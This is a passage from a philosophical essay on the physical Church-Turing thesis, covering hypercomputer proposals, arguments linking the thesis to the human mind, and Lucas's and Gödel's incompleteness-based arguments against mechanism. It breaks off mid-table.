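Anyone who looks at the square at time 2 sees the right answer. An ordinary universal machine would write the same symbols in the same order, but someone who saw a 0 would never know whether it was final. The method works because the answer square changes at most once. If the machine switched the square between 0 and 1 infinitely many times before time 2, its description would not determine what the square held at time 2.

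The accelerating machine refutes the maximality thesis if "any machine" includes machines that break the laws of physics. It has no physical support, since if the squares are a centimetre wide and the first step takes a second, a head that moves one square per step has to exceed the speed of light on step 36. Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, adds in *Alan Turing: the logical and physical basis of computing* (2007) that such a machine could finish any computation within any given time, however short. He thinks "accelerated" is too mild a word for a machine that would require such a different world.

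Davies (2001) designed a version that respects a speed limit. Each machine in a series does one step of the simulation and then builds a smaller, faster copy of itself to do the next. This would work in a Newtonian world where matter can be divided forever, but Davies pointed out that it is impossible in a world made of atoms.

Relativistic computers have a better claim, because nothing in them has to speed up or shrink. Einstein's equations have solutions, called Malament-Hogarth spacetimes, in which one traveller's endless future lies entirely in the past of an event that another traveller reaches in finite time. An observer could send a computer along the endless path to run a program and signal if it halts, then take the short route, which might last an hour. If no signal has arrived by the end of that route, the program never halts.

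This arrangement obeys Gandy's limits on size and speed but violates his first principle. When the observer concludes that the program never halts, the computer has no last state from which the rule F could produce that result. Copeland and Shagrir still call the system deterministic, because its starting state fixes the outcome.

It has partial physical support, since an accepted theory has the required solutions, but nobody knows whether our universe contains a region like this. Large rotating black holes are the best candidates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) lists further obstacles: the nearest suitable black hole is probably out of reach, unlimited memory may require unlimited matter, and a machine that runs forever will break down with probability 1. Supporters propose groups of machines that reproduce and correct one another, but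 these seem to need even more matter.

### Simulation to any chosen accuracy

Two physicists stated versions of the physical thesis in 1985. Stephen Wolfram wrote that universal computers "can simulate any physical system". David Deutsch stated the principle that a universal computing machine "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system. Both presented their claims as physical versions of the Church-Turing thesis, although neither claim is about effective methods.

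Deutsch noticed that his principle is false in classical physics if the universal machine is a Turing machine. The angle of a pendulum can be any real number in a range, and most real numbers have no program that writes out their digits, so a Turing machine cannot even represent the pendulum's exact state. Deutsch therefore proposed a universal quantum computer, which he said, without proof, could simulate every such system perfectly. Copeland and Shagrir later kept the Turing machine and weakened "perfectly" to "to any specified degree of accuracy". For example, a Turing machine needs only a few digits to represent the pendulum's angle to within a millionth of a degree.

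Even the weaker thesis could be false, as an example by Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards shows. They proved in 1981 that the ordinary equation for waves in three dimensions can lead from a computable starting wave to an uncomputable result. A round wave gives an idea of how this can happen. Let f(r) be its height at distance r from the centre before anything moves, and choose units in which waves travel a distance of 1 in a time of 1. The height at the centre at time t is then

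f(t) + t × f′(t),

where f′ is the slope of f. At time 1 the height at the centre therefore depends on the slope at distance 1.

We can use the computable totals from the previous section, which rise towards an uncomputable limit. We give the wave a slope equal to the first total at the points 1/2 away from r = 1, the second total at the points 1/4 away, the third at the points 1/8 away, and so on, with gradual changes in between. The slope at r = 1 is then the uncomputable limit. The heights are still computable, because we can make the part where the slope is uncertain so narrow that it hardly affects them. If f(1) is 0, the height at the centre at time 1 is the uncomputable limit, and no program can calculate it to arbitrary accuracy.

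According to Copeland's encyclopedia article, it is an open question whether such a starting wave is physically possible. In my example, if the unit is a metre, the 33rd total belongs at a distance about the width of an atom, and air or water has no slope at smaller scales.

For waves in matter, the example is therefore merely conceivable. Light is not made of atoms, but Hodges points out in *Machines and Oracles* that halving a metre about 116 times gives the Planck length, and that standard theory implies nobody can measure anything smaller.

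Gandy doubted that continuous systems could be used to determine whether programs halt. In an unpublished 1993 manuscript, he claimed that nobody could design an analogue machine to do this correctly for, say, the first thousand programs without knowing a limit on how long the ones that halt can run. Anyone who knew the limit could run each program for that long and would not need the machine. Gandy offered this claim as a challenge and did not think it could be proved in general.

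There can be questions about a system that no program can answer, even if a Turing machine can simulate the system. The halting problem is an example for universal machines. Toby Cubitt and colleagues found a similar case in quantum physics when they studied whether a material has a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. For the model materials they designed, answering this from a description of the forces between particles is at least as hard as solving the halting problem. Cubitt concedes that the models are somewhat artificial. Even if real materials behaved this way, they would not refute the physical thesis, which only requires that a machine can simulate them.

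### Bold and modest versions

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini distinguishes between bold versions of the physical thesis, in which Turing machines can compute everything that physical systems do, and a modest version about what people could use physical systems to compute.

Bold versions of the thesis are easy to refute in uninteresting ways. Suppose someone watches a radioactive sample and writes 1 for each second in which an atom decays and 0 for each second in which none does. If decay is truly random, the endless sequence is almost certainly uncomputable, for the same reason that an endless sequence of coin tosses is. But nobody could use the sample to answer a question of their choosing.

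The modest version is that every function people can compute by physical means is Turing-computable. Piccinini counts a process as computing only if it meets these conditions:

1. Users can read its inputs and outputs without error, which rules out exact real numbers.
2. A rule that doesn't mention the process fixes the right output for each input. Radioactive decay has no such rule.
3. Users can repeat the process.
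4. Users can choose the input.
5. Someone could build the system.
6. The system doesn't break down before it finishes.

The accelerating machine meets the first four conditions but not the fifth. The modest version has good support, mainly because the known proposals for hypercomputers all face specific physical obstacles. Every computer built so far also computes only Turing-computable functions, but this is weaker evidence because engineers designed most of these machines to follow rules that a clerk could follow.

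Quantum computers are a useful test because they exist and do not work like a clerk. A description of n quantum bits takes 2ⁿ numbers, and each operation changes those numbers by a known rule. A Turing machine can store and update the whole list to any accuracy it needs, so quantum computers compute no new functions. They can be much faster, however. Simulating 300 quantum bits this way would take a list of about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. In 1994 Peter Shor found quantum methods that were far faster than any ordinary method then known for certain problems, including factoring.

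Arrighi and Dowek (2011), in *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory*, call quantum computation "innocuous to computability theory" for this reason. They add that current quantum theory could still allow violations of the physical thesis, and they use postulates like Gandy's to identify when it does. Tien Kieu proposed one such violation, a quantum system that would determine whether any given polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, which no Turing machine can do. The system would need infinite precision, and its users would have to know when it had reached the answer, which is also an uncomputable problem.

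### What Turing meant by "machine"

Copeland and Hodges disagree about whether Turing held one of the wider theses. Hodges wrote in a biography that Turing discovered a universal machine that "could take over the work of any machine". Copeland objected that this should say "any Turing machine", since Turing's 1939 paper describes abstract machines that can do more because an "oracle" supplies them with the values of an uncomputable function in single steps. In *What would Alan Turing have done after 1954?*, Hodges (2002) replied that Turing introduced the oracle for use in pure logic and wrote that it "cannot be a machine".

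Hodges's main evidence is Church's 1937 review of Turing's paper. Church described a computable sequence as one that a computing machine could write down, "occupying a finite space and with working parts of finite size", and treated the human calculator as a special case. He can't have meant "Turing machine" by "computing machine", because he coined the term "Turing machine" in the same review. Church was supervising Turing's doctoral work at the time, and there is no record that Turing objected. Hodges notes in his encyclopedia entry on Turing that in 1939 Turing explained a purely mechanical process as "one which could be carried out by a machine".

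Copeland answers that Turing often used "machine" to mean "Turing machine". In a 1947 lecture, Turing said that "machine process" meant a process that could be carried out by "the type of machine I was considering" in 1936. Copeland also points out that Church's summary was inaccurate, because Turing's paper doesn't require a finite space or parts of finite size. He finds no text in which Turing accepts the maximality thesis or the physical thesis, and concludes that nobody knows whether Turing would have accepted them.

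Hodges makes a good case that Church, and perhaps Turing, saw no important difference between a person following rules and a finite machine. But Turing's silence about Church's review of his paper is weak evidence of what he believed, and neither man gave an argument about machines in general. Hodges accepts that neither examined what a machine "occupying a finite space" could do, although both worked among leading physicists.

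In a 1951 radio talk, Turing said that a computer could imitate the brain only if the brain's behaviour is "in principle predictable by calculation", and he mentioned the physicist Arthur Eddington's argument that quantum mechanics makes such prediction impossible. Hodges considers this the only sentence in Turing's work that points to something physical Turing machines might not capture. Turing presented predictability as a condition of his argument about the brain and did not claim that his 1936 paper had established it.

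## The arguments from the thesis to the human mind

Turing's argument about the brain needed the premise from physics that calculation could in principle predict what the brain will do. Other writers have tried to reach the same conclusion from the Church-Turing thesis alone, or only from the fact that people are mortal. The four main arguments differ in how much of human thought they cover and in what they assume besides the thesis.

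### Following a rule

The safest argument keeps to the kind of work that the thesis is about:

1. A certain function is calculable by an effective method.
2. Every function that is calculable by an effective method is computable by a Turing machine.
3. Therefore a Turing machine computes this function.

The conclusion follows, and the second premise is the thesis itself. Turing reported in 1948 that logicians agreed on the thesis, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this "no less true today". The argument covers everything that human computers did for a living. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, explained digital computers as machines intended to carry out whatever a human computer could do, and added that the human computer "has no authority to deviate" from the rules. In 1948 he had written that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, "subject to strict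 discipline", is in effect a universal machine.

The argument can apply even when a person doesn't follow an effective method, because its first premise concerns the function, not how a particular person finds its values. Someone may see immediately that 37 × 43 = 1,591, but multiplication has an effective method, so a machine can give the same answer. The same is true of finding the best move in chess. A clerk with unlimited time could go through every possible continuation, although no grandmaster plays that way.

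The argument is limited because someone has to establish its first premise separately for each ability. In 1936 nobody could have written instructions that would let a clerk recognise a friend in a photograph without using insight. Engineers have since built programs that recognise faces, and a clerk could in principle carry out their arithmetic by hand, so an effective method for this task does exist. But the evidence for that method comes from the programs, which the thesis gave no reason to expect.

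### From nerve nets to organisms

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), a neurophysiologist and a young logician in Chicago, were the first to connect the new theory of computation with the brain in print. At each tick of a common clock, each of their model neurons either fires or stays silent, depending on the signals that reached it from other neurons. A neuron can be wired to fire only if two others have both just fired, or if at least one of them has, and larger nets can carry out more complicated logical operations. One net offered a possible explanation of an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin only briefly. In this net, the neuron for the sensation of heat fires either when the heat receptor fires or when the cold receptor fires once and then stops.

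In a single paragraph, McCulloch and Pitts added that a net with a tape, and with devices for reading and writing on it, computes exactly the numbers that a Turing machine can. They thought this gave the exact definitions of computability a "psychological justification": those definitions cover any number that "can be computed by an organism", and conversely. (Their list of definitions included "Kleene's primitive recursiveness". That must be a slip, since the Ackermann-Péter function is computable but not primitive recursive.)

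The tape is essential. A net of ten neurons has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of firing. Suppose it has to tell whether two rows of strokes, which reach it one stroke at a time, are equally long. The first row could have any of the 1,025 lengths from 0 to 1,024, so at least two lengths leave the net in the same pattern. Suppose these are 300 and 700. If the second row has 300 strokes, the net will give the same answer whether the first had 300 or 700, and one of those answers will be wrong. A larger net fails in the same way on longer rows. A Turing machine can compare rows of any length by crossing off strokes on its tape in pairs, one from each row.

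McCulloch and Pitts knew that nets without a tape are weaker than Turing machines, but many later writers credit them with a proof that their nets can compute whatever a Turing machine can. Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, points out that they proved nothing about what their nets compute, although they called the results "easily shown". Kleene worked out what the nets can compute some years later. McCulloch helped to spread the mistake by writing to a colleague that the paper showed such nets "can compute any computable number".

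Even with the tape, the claim about organisms follows from the claim about nets only if brains work like these nets, in which all neurons run on one clock and a fixed pattern of connections represents learning. McCulloch and Pitts simplified their neurons deliberately, and few people would now accept the model as an account of real neurons.

### From the thesis straight to the mind

McCulloch and Pitts used a theory of the brain to support the exact definition of computability. Later writers reversed the argument and used the definition to support a theory of the brain:

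- Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) gives several versions of the thesis. The standard one concerns methods for sorting numbers into two classes. According to the "AI version", a computer can simulate mental processes of any sort if its programming language can express all the partial recursive functions.
- Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote in 1983 that whatever is computable is Turing-computable, and that a computer can therefore in principle simulate the mind-brain, "assuming, with some safety, that what the mind-brain does is computable".
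- John Searle, best known as a critic of the idea that programs can think, wrote in 1992 that a computer can simulate the brain's operations. He took this to follow "trivially" from Church's thesis, which he described as the claim that a computer can simulate anything with a precise enough description as a set of steps.
- Kurzweil (1992), in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence, Part 2*, gave the thesis a "positive side": if humans can solve a problem or engage in some intelligent activity, people can ultimately build machines that do the same.

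Hofstadter's version is a claim in its own right and the others are partly arguments, but anyone who wants to derive such a claim from the thesis has to argue roughly like this:

1. Every computable function is computable by a Turing machine.
2. Whatever the mind does amounts to computing computable functions.
3. Therefore a Turing machine can do whatever the mind does.

The first premise is the thesis only if "computable" means calculable by an effective method. In that sense, the second premise is a strong claim, because it implies that a clerk with enough paper could work out what someone will say at dinner by following rules, without insight. The Churchlands could assume it "with some safety" only because they had a weaker sense of "computable" in mind. In 1990 they wrote that a standard computer, with the right program and enough memory and time, can compute "any rule-governed input-output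 function". The halting function is a counterexample, since it has a definite rule but no computer can compute it.

Searle's wording has a similar problem, because the accelerating machine of the previous section can be described precisely as a set of ordinary steps, yet no Turing machine can produce the answer it would leave on its tape. Kurzweil's formulation covers all intelligent activity, whereas the thesis concerns only methods that require no intelligence. Hofstadter's mention of partial recursive functions makes the AI version look more mathematical than it is. A language that can express all of these functions can express whatever a mind does only if what a mind does is partial recursive, which no theorem about the language can establish.

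Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, takes the term "Church-Turing fallacy" from Copeland. The fallacy is to suppose that the thesis, or some theorem of Church's or Turing's, implies that if the mind is some kind of mechanism, a Turing machine can simulate it. Perhaps the earliest example is von Neumann's 1951 claim that McCulloch and Pitts's result proves that a finite neural net can realise anything that people can put "completely and unambiguously" into words. But a finite net cannot compute the halting function, which people can describe completely in a sentence, or even compare two rows of strokes that may be of any length.

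The fallacy is easy to commit. Piccinini later worried in a blog post, *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, that he might have committed it in a sentence of his encyclopedia entry on artificial intelligence.

A legitimate argument is that if neural activity is computation in the ordinary sense, then by the thesis a Turing machine can compute the same functions. But this assumes that brains compute, which is the claim most people want an argument for. That claim could be false in two ways. Brains might generate values of an uncomputable function, or they might work by some process that isn't computation at all, as stomachs do. Copeland contrasts computation by Turing machine with the first possibility, and Piccinini widens the contrast to include the second.

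### Two attempts to supply the missing premise

Some philosophers have tried to show, without waiting for neuroscience, that everything the mind does falls under the thesis.

Judson Webb's 1980 argument extends Turing's limits from the clerk to the whole person. On this view, people have finitely many internal states and can tell apart only finitely many states of their surroundings. Their internal state and surroundings together determine what they do next and which internal state they enter. If all of this is true, a finite table describes the person, and a Turing machine can follow the table.

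Piccinini replies that Turing's reasons apply only to someone who is calculating. A clerk's states must be few and distinct so that written instructions can replace them. Nobody needs written instructions to fall in love or catch a ball, so this reason doesn't apply outside calculation. Neuroscientists usually describe neurons with continuously varying quantities, which allow infinitely many possible states. Random noise in the brain might prevent very small differences between states from having any reliable effect, in which case Webb's finite table would be a good approximation. But we would have to learn that by studying neurons, because an analysis of calculation can't establish it.

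Daniel Dennett argued in 1978 that a psychological theory cannot explain intelligence by appeal to an intelligent part of the mind, because the intelligence of that part, in effect a little person inside the head, would still need explaining. A complete theory must therefore end with parts that need no intelligence. Dennett compared these parts with effective procedures, which "any fool can do", and concluded that the parts fall within the scope of Church's thesis.

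The first half of this is convincing. Piccinini accepts the second half too for theories that explain behaviour by procedures: a psychologist who postulates a procedure that no Turing machine could carry out must explain how a brain carries it out. However, a part of a mechanism can be unintelligent without following a procedure. The molecules in Doyle's example settle into equilibrium mindlessly, but that does not show that a clerk could calculate the result.

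### The brain as a physical system

A more promising argument drops the thesis and starts from physics:

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. A Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen accuracy.
3. A sufficiently accurate simulation of a brain would produce the same behaviour as the brain.
4. Therefore a Turing machine with the right program can reproduce a person's behaviour.

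The second premise is the physical thesis, which is weaker than Deutsch's principle but still a conjecture. Copeland discusses a broader claim in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This claim, which he calls the simulation thesis, is that a Turing machine can simulate any process that has a mathematical description. The accelerating machine is a counterexample if the thesis covers imaginary processes. It is not known whether the thesis holds for processes that obey the actual laws of physics.

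Turing argued in much this way in his 1951 radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*. He said that one can program a digital computer to work out what any rival calculating machine would print, so it can replace that machine, though not a bulldozer or a telescope. So if brains are "a sort of machine", a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. He stated that this assumes the brain's behaviour is predictable by calculation and the computer has enough storage and speed. He thought that people could reasonably challenge these assumptions, and was more careful here than many who later cited him.

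The argument requires only part of the second premise, that a Turing machine can simulate brains. This narrower claim has better support than the general one. Piccinini sees little reason to think that neural mechanisms, which are small and confined to a small region, have access to the exotic resources that hypercomputer designs require, such as Malament-Hogarth spacetimes. Copeland, however, thinks it is still an open question whether a finished neuroscience will need uncomputable functions. I know of no evidence that it will, but that is a question for physics and biology.

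A brain responds to its surroundings, so a simulation of it needs input too, and an uncomputable input could lead to an uncomputable output. This isn't a problem in a conversation, because the other speaker supplies the input and the program only has to work out the reply. The brain may also be partly random, in which case no program can predict exactly what it will do. Turing suggested giving the machine a random element too, such as "a roulette wheel or a supply of radium", but added that this isn't really necessary, because a machine's behaviour can look random to anyone who doesn't know how it works.

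The conclusion is also too weak to support computationalism, the view that the mind is, or works as, a computing system, though some who use the argument would like it to. Computationalists want to explain what is special about minds, but a premise about every physical system applies to stomachs and thunderstorms as much as to brains. As Piccinini puts it, defending computationalism this way makes it trivial. Supporting computationalism requires evidence that brains compute in a sense in which stomachs don't.

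### Systems that nobody can model

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reject the physical argument and hold that human-level machine intelligence is impossible because a brain in its surroundings is a complex system. Such a system keeps evolving, exchanges energy and information with a changing environment, and has no stable set of possible states. They argue that scientists can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes, and that a computer can run only models that someone has obtained.

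Landgrebe and Smith also argue that human behaviour is non-ergodic, so that no sample of past behaviour is an adequate basis for a model of it. In a non-ergodic process, the average across a group is a poor guide to what will happen to one member over time. Their example, taken from the physicist Ole Peters, is a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. The average factor is 1.05, so the average wealth of a very large group grows by 5% a round, and after 100 rounds it is about 131 times its starting value. But a player who wins 50 rounds and loses 50 ends up with 0.9⁵⁰, or about half of one percent, of the original sum.

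A program of a few lines can play the gamble, so non-ergodic processes need not be hard to simulate. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the example is much simpler than a real complex system. Their case depends on the claim that no adequate model is available, which is also their main objection to the physical argument. To apply that argument to a brain, someone would have to specify the forces and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, as well as the environment, and nobody can measure all that.

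This is true, but it doesn't contradict the argument's conclusion. Landgrebe and Smith write that they do not claim that a complex system's dynamics are "uncomputable once known". They therefore allow that a suitable program may exist, but deny that anyone can find it by building a model. Their own conclusion needs a further premise, that a machine can be made to behave as people do only by modelling the whole system that produces human behaviour. That premise is doubtful, since a chess program can beat its programmers without a model of anybody's brain.

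Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, had already replied to an earlier version of their case. He reconstructed it as two arguments and granted in both that some complex systems cannot be modelled accurately.

The first argument is that people cope in a world full of such systems. If our brains were computers, we could cope only by modelling some of these systems accurately, which is impossible. Simon answers that the argument depends on what "cope" means. If it means doing as well as someone who had accurate models, we don't cope, since nobody knows today, for example, whether it will rain on a given afternoon next year. If it means something less, such as getting through most days unharmed, computation could help us do it without accurate models, much as a rough forecast helps someone decide whether to take an umbrella.

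The second argument is that the brain is one of these systems, so no computer can emulate it faithfully, and therefore it isn't a computer. Simon distinguishes between emulating a type and emulating a token. Emulating a token means reproducing one particular brain's course exactly. Perhaps no computer can do this, but it doesn't follow that the brain is not a computer. Emulating the type only requires a machine to work the way brains of that kind do, and the lack of an exact model doesn't rule this out. Simon calls this the Argument from Synthetic Music. A synthesiser can play convincing piano music without copying any actual performance vibration by vibration.

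The distinction also helps answer another of Landgrebe and Smith's objections, that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of events and could not predict an open environment. Humans can't predict an open environment either, so a machine that was no better at it would still have reproduced human behaviour.

### Chaos and rounding

A different objection concerns how digital computers store numbers. Highfield (2026), in *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*, describes work by Peter Coveney, Bruce Boghosian and Hongyan Wang on a simple chaotic process. The process starts with a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by a constant, keeps only the part after the decimal point, and repeats. For some constants, computers get the long-run behaviour completely wrong.

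Doubling is the easiest case to follow. Starting from 0.1, the exact values go 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and then back to 0.2, forever. A computer that keeps eight binary places has to store 0.1 as 26/256, which is slightly too large.

| Step | Exact value | Value with eight binary places |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1016 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2031 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4063 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8125 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6250 |
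| 5 | 0.2 | 0.2500 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.5000 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0 |

Each doubling moves the binary digits one place to the left and drops any digit that passes the point, so after at most eight steps the value is 0. The 64-bit numbers of an ordinary computer take longer, but starting from 0.1 they also reach 0, at step 55, and stay there. This is why Highfield says that extra precision doesn't cure the problem. He concludes that if a mind depends on faithfully reproducing a living brain's dynamics, we should not assume that a digital machine can reproduce them.

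The finding applies to computers that keep a fixed number of digits, and a Turing machine doesn't have this limit. It can store 0.1 as the pair of numbers 1 and 10 and double it exactly forever. If a program can write out the digits of the starting number, the machine can also find the value after n steps to k binary places by working out n + k places of the starting number. For 1,000 steps and 20 places, it needs 1,020. The number of digits needed grows with the length of the run but is always finite, which is all that the second premise of the physical argument requires.

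Chaos is a more serious problem when the starting point comes from measurement. If the error doubles at each step, an error of one millionth grows to more than a half in 19 steps. If brains are chaotic, a simulation that starts from measurements of someone's brain will soon diverge from what the person goes on to do, however good the program is.

Whether this matters depends on what the simulation has to match. If a few molecules in someone's brain had been in different places this morning, the person might have chosen different words at lunch, but those words would still have been typical of that person. It seems reasonable to ask no more of a machine than typical behavior. Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell from typed answers which of two hidden players is the machine, uses the same standard. The machine has to give the kind of answers a human would give, but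 they don't have to match what a particular person would have said at that moment.

This reply weakens the third premise to a claim about typical behaviour, and the doubling example shows that even typical behaviour can go wrong. From almost every starting point, exact doubling gives values that are below 0.5 half the time and above it half the time, but the rounded values always end up at 0. A simple remedy in this case is to add a random digit at the end after each doubling, so that the machine never runs out of digits. Nobody yet knows which features a simulation of a brain has to get right for its behaviour to be typical. This is a reason to design simulations carefully, but no reason to think that every possible program would fail.

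### A table of all the answers

One argument needs no assumption about how the brain works:

1. A mortal person gives only finitely many answers.
2. For every finite list of questions and answers, some recursive function gives the same answers.
3. Therefore some program gives all of that person's answers.

The second premise is a theorem, and the proof takes a few lines. Let eq(x, y) = 1 ∸ ((x ∸ y) + (y ∸ x)), which is 1 if x and y are equal and 0 otherwise. Suppose that somebody answers only three questions in a lifetime, with the code numbers 3, 8 and 20, and that the answers have the code numbers 5, 1 and 12. Then the function

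f(x) = 5 × eq(x, 3) + 1 × eq(x, 8) + 12 × eq(x, 20)

has the value 5 at 3, 1 at 8, 12 at 20 and 0 everywhere else. It is primitive recursive, and so are the functions for longer lists, which just have more terms. Unbounded search isn't needed.

People may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the argument takes the whole conversation so far as the input. It can also cover answers that a person would have given but never did. If conversations are limited to typed text of some maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, and a table can have an entry for each. The table would be absurdly large, but the argument only requires that it exist. Where the person's reply depends on chance, the table can hold one of the possible replies.

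The argument is therefore correct if its conclusion is read literally. But it explains nothing about the mind, because it applies equally to anything that produces a finite list. Some program gives the results of the next thousand tosses of a coin. Some program correctly lists which of the first thousand programs stop on input 0, although no program does this for all programs. If a person could see whether any given program stops, they would still give only finitely many answers before dying, and a table would reproduce them all. So the argument can't distinguish a mind that works like a Turing machine from one that does what no Turing machine can.

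The table also leaves out whatever made the answers correct. A child who has learned to add can find a sum she has never seen before. A table of her past sums doesn't give the answer to a new one unless someone has worked it out and entered it. This is another reason, besides the one discussed with Kalmár's objection, for requiring a single method that works for every input.

The argument also doesn't help anyone write the program. In his radio talk, Turing compared programming a computer to behave like a brain with writing a treatise about family life on Mars while on a desert island. The writer would have too little paper and wouldn't know what to write.

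| Argument | What it assumes | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-following | The Church-Turing thesis, and an effective method for the function in question | A Turing machine computes that function |
| Direct | The Church-Turing thesis, and that whatever the mind does is calculable by an effective method | A Turing machine can do whatever the mind does, but the thesis gives no support to the second assumption |
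| Physical | The brain is a finite physical system, a Turing machine can simulate such systems (or at least brains), and an accurate or typical simulation is enough to match behaviour | Some program behaves as a person would, whether or not brains compute and whether or not anyone can find the program |
| Finite-table | A person gives finitely many answers, or there are finitely many possible conversations | Some program contains the answers, as it would for any finite list |

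## Whether humans can compute what no machine can

If people could work out every value of some function that no Turing machine computes, a Turing machine could not simulate brains, and the physical argument would fail. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have both used Gödel's first incompleteness theorem to argue that mathematicians have such an ability. A person gives only finitely many answers in a lifetime, and a machine could store them all in a table, so the claim has to be about what people could prove with unlimited time and paper.

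### A truth that a formal system cannot prove

A formal system consists of axioms and rules that let a clerk check whether a given text is a proof. A machine can therefore go through all texts in order and print every theorem. Let F be a formal system that contains the standard axioms of arithmetic. Whenever a program stops, F can prove that it does, because each step of the finished calculation can be verified in F.

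By the recursion theorem, there is a program p that searches for a proof in F of the statement G, "program p never stops", and halts if it finds one.

- If F proves G, the search succeeds and p stops. F then also proves that p stops, so it proves both a statement and its negation, which makes it inconsistent.
- So if F is consistent, it does not prove G. The search then never ends, which means that G is true.

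Every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic therefore leaves some true statement unproved. Gödel proved this in 1931 using a different sentence, and the result applies to the strongest systems of set theory as well as to arithmetic.

The argument is simple enough to formalize in F. F therefore proves "if F is consistent, then G", and a machine that prints F's theorems will print this one. If F also proved "F is consistent", it would prove G in one more step. But a consistent F cannot prove G, so it cannot prove its own consistency either. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

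### Lucas's game

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Any machine that produces truths of arithmetic corresponds to a formal system F, whose theorems are the statements that the machine can produce as true.
2. If F is consistent and contains simple arithmetic, it does not prove its Gödel sentence G.
3. A person can see that G is true.
4. Therefore the person can do something that the machine cannot, and the machine is not an adequate model of the mind.

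Lucas accepted that people might build machines to imitate any single piece of mental behaviour, and that machines might outdo us in nearly every respect. His argument requires only that each machine fail in at least one thing a human mind can do.

An engineer could add G to the machine's axioms, but the enlarged system would have a Gödel sentence of its own. The machine could also add such sentences automatically, one after another, but its rule for adding them would still be finite, so the result would be another formal system with a Gödel sentence. Turing had argued in 1950 that each of these victories is a "petty triumph" over one machine, and that nobody triumphs over all machines at once. Lucas answered that the mechanist, who holds that minds are machines, has to produce a single machine that matches the mind. He compared the dispute to a game in which the mechanist first presents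 a definite machine, and Lucas then finds something it can't do.

The trouble is in the third premise. Gödel's theorem gives Lucas only the statement "if F is consistent, then G", which the machine can prove too. To conclude G itself, he has to know that F is consistent.

Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives an example of how hard it can be to tell whether a system is consistent. Add the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the primes, to the standard axioms of arithmetic. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a certain program never stops. If it is false, the program stops and the axioms prove this, so the enlarged system is inconsistent. If it is true, the enlarged system contains only truths and is consistent. When Koellner wrote, nobody knew whether the hypothesis was true. A proof found with AI settled it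 in November 2026, so we now know that the system is consistent, but no one could have seen this just by looking at the axioms.

The example works for any program x. The axioms of arithmetic plus the statement "x never stops" are consistent exactly when x never stops. Someone who could tell whether any given formal system is consistent could therefore solve the halting problem. If Lucas's third premise relies on such an ability, it assumes what he set out to prove.

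### Can we know that we are consistent?

Lucas tried to get around the difficulty by arguing that if the mechanist is right that F describes us, then F is consistent provided that we are. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had suggested to him that we might be inconsistent machines. Lucas replied that an inconsistent system proves every statement, whereas people reject most statements and withdraw a contradiction when someone points it out. He thought that we are "not so much inconsistent as fallible", and that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all.

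This is a reasonable defence of trusting our reasoning in general, but such trust is not enough for the argument, because a system can be inconsistent for years without anyone noticing. Church devised the λ-calculus for a system of logic that Kleene and Barkley Rosser proved inconsistent in 1935. Before then, Church had not been willing to assert every statement, even though his system could prove them all.

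Even if we grant that we know we are consistent, Lucas gets only another conditional: if he is F, then F is consistent and G is true. He can't drop the "if" without knowing that he is F. In *Satan stultified*, a reply to his critics, Lucas (1968) described his argument as a schema for disproving any particular version of mechanism that someone puts forward, not as a direct proof that the mind is more than a machine. The argument is therefore more modest than it first looked, since mechanism could be true even if no mechanist could ever identify the right machine.

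### Being a machine without knowing which

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion. In a 1951 lecture he distinguished between the mathematical statements that are true and those that the human mind could in principle prove. Suppose that everything we can prove is true, and that some formal system F proves exactly what we can prove. Then F is consistent, so its Gödel sentence G is true and F does not prove it. Since F proves everything we can, we can't prove G. We can't prove its negation either, because the negation is false.

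Gödel's disjunction is that either no machine can produce exactly the mathematics that the human mind can prove, or there are mathematical truths that the human mind can never prove, or both. Gödel called this a "mathematically established fact". He believed the first alternative and rejected the second, but did not think he could prove either.

Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, a paper first published in 1967, worked out in detail what Lucas could get from Gödel's theorems. Let W be a machine, and suppose that three things are true of it:

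- I can prove that W's theorems include basic arithmetic.
- I can prove that everything W proves is something I can prove.
- W proves everything that I can prove.

I prove only truths, and I can use this fact in a proof. By the second assumption, I can therefore prove that W is consistent. By the third, W can also prove its own consistency. A consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot do this, so W is inconsistent, and by the second assumption so am I. This contradicts the assumption that I prove only truths.

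At least one of the three must therefore be false, but Gödel's theorems don't determine which. Lucas concluded that it was the third. Benacerraf pointed out that the third could be true if the first or second were false and I were a machine with a program too complicated for me to identify. He wrote that I could not then obey Socrates' injunction to know myself.

Koellner's formal study makes this possibility precise. He uses a system called EAT, which combines the axioms of arithmetic with principles about truth and about what an idealised mathematician can prove. The principles are generous to Lucas. The mathematician can prove every truth of first-order logic and everything that follows from what she can prove. Whatever she can prove is true, and when she can prove something, she can also prove that she can. Gödel's disjunction is a theorem of EAT. The fate of mechanism depends on how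 one states it:

| Claim | Status in EAT |
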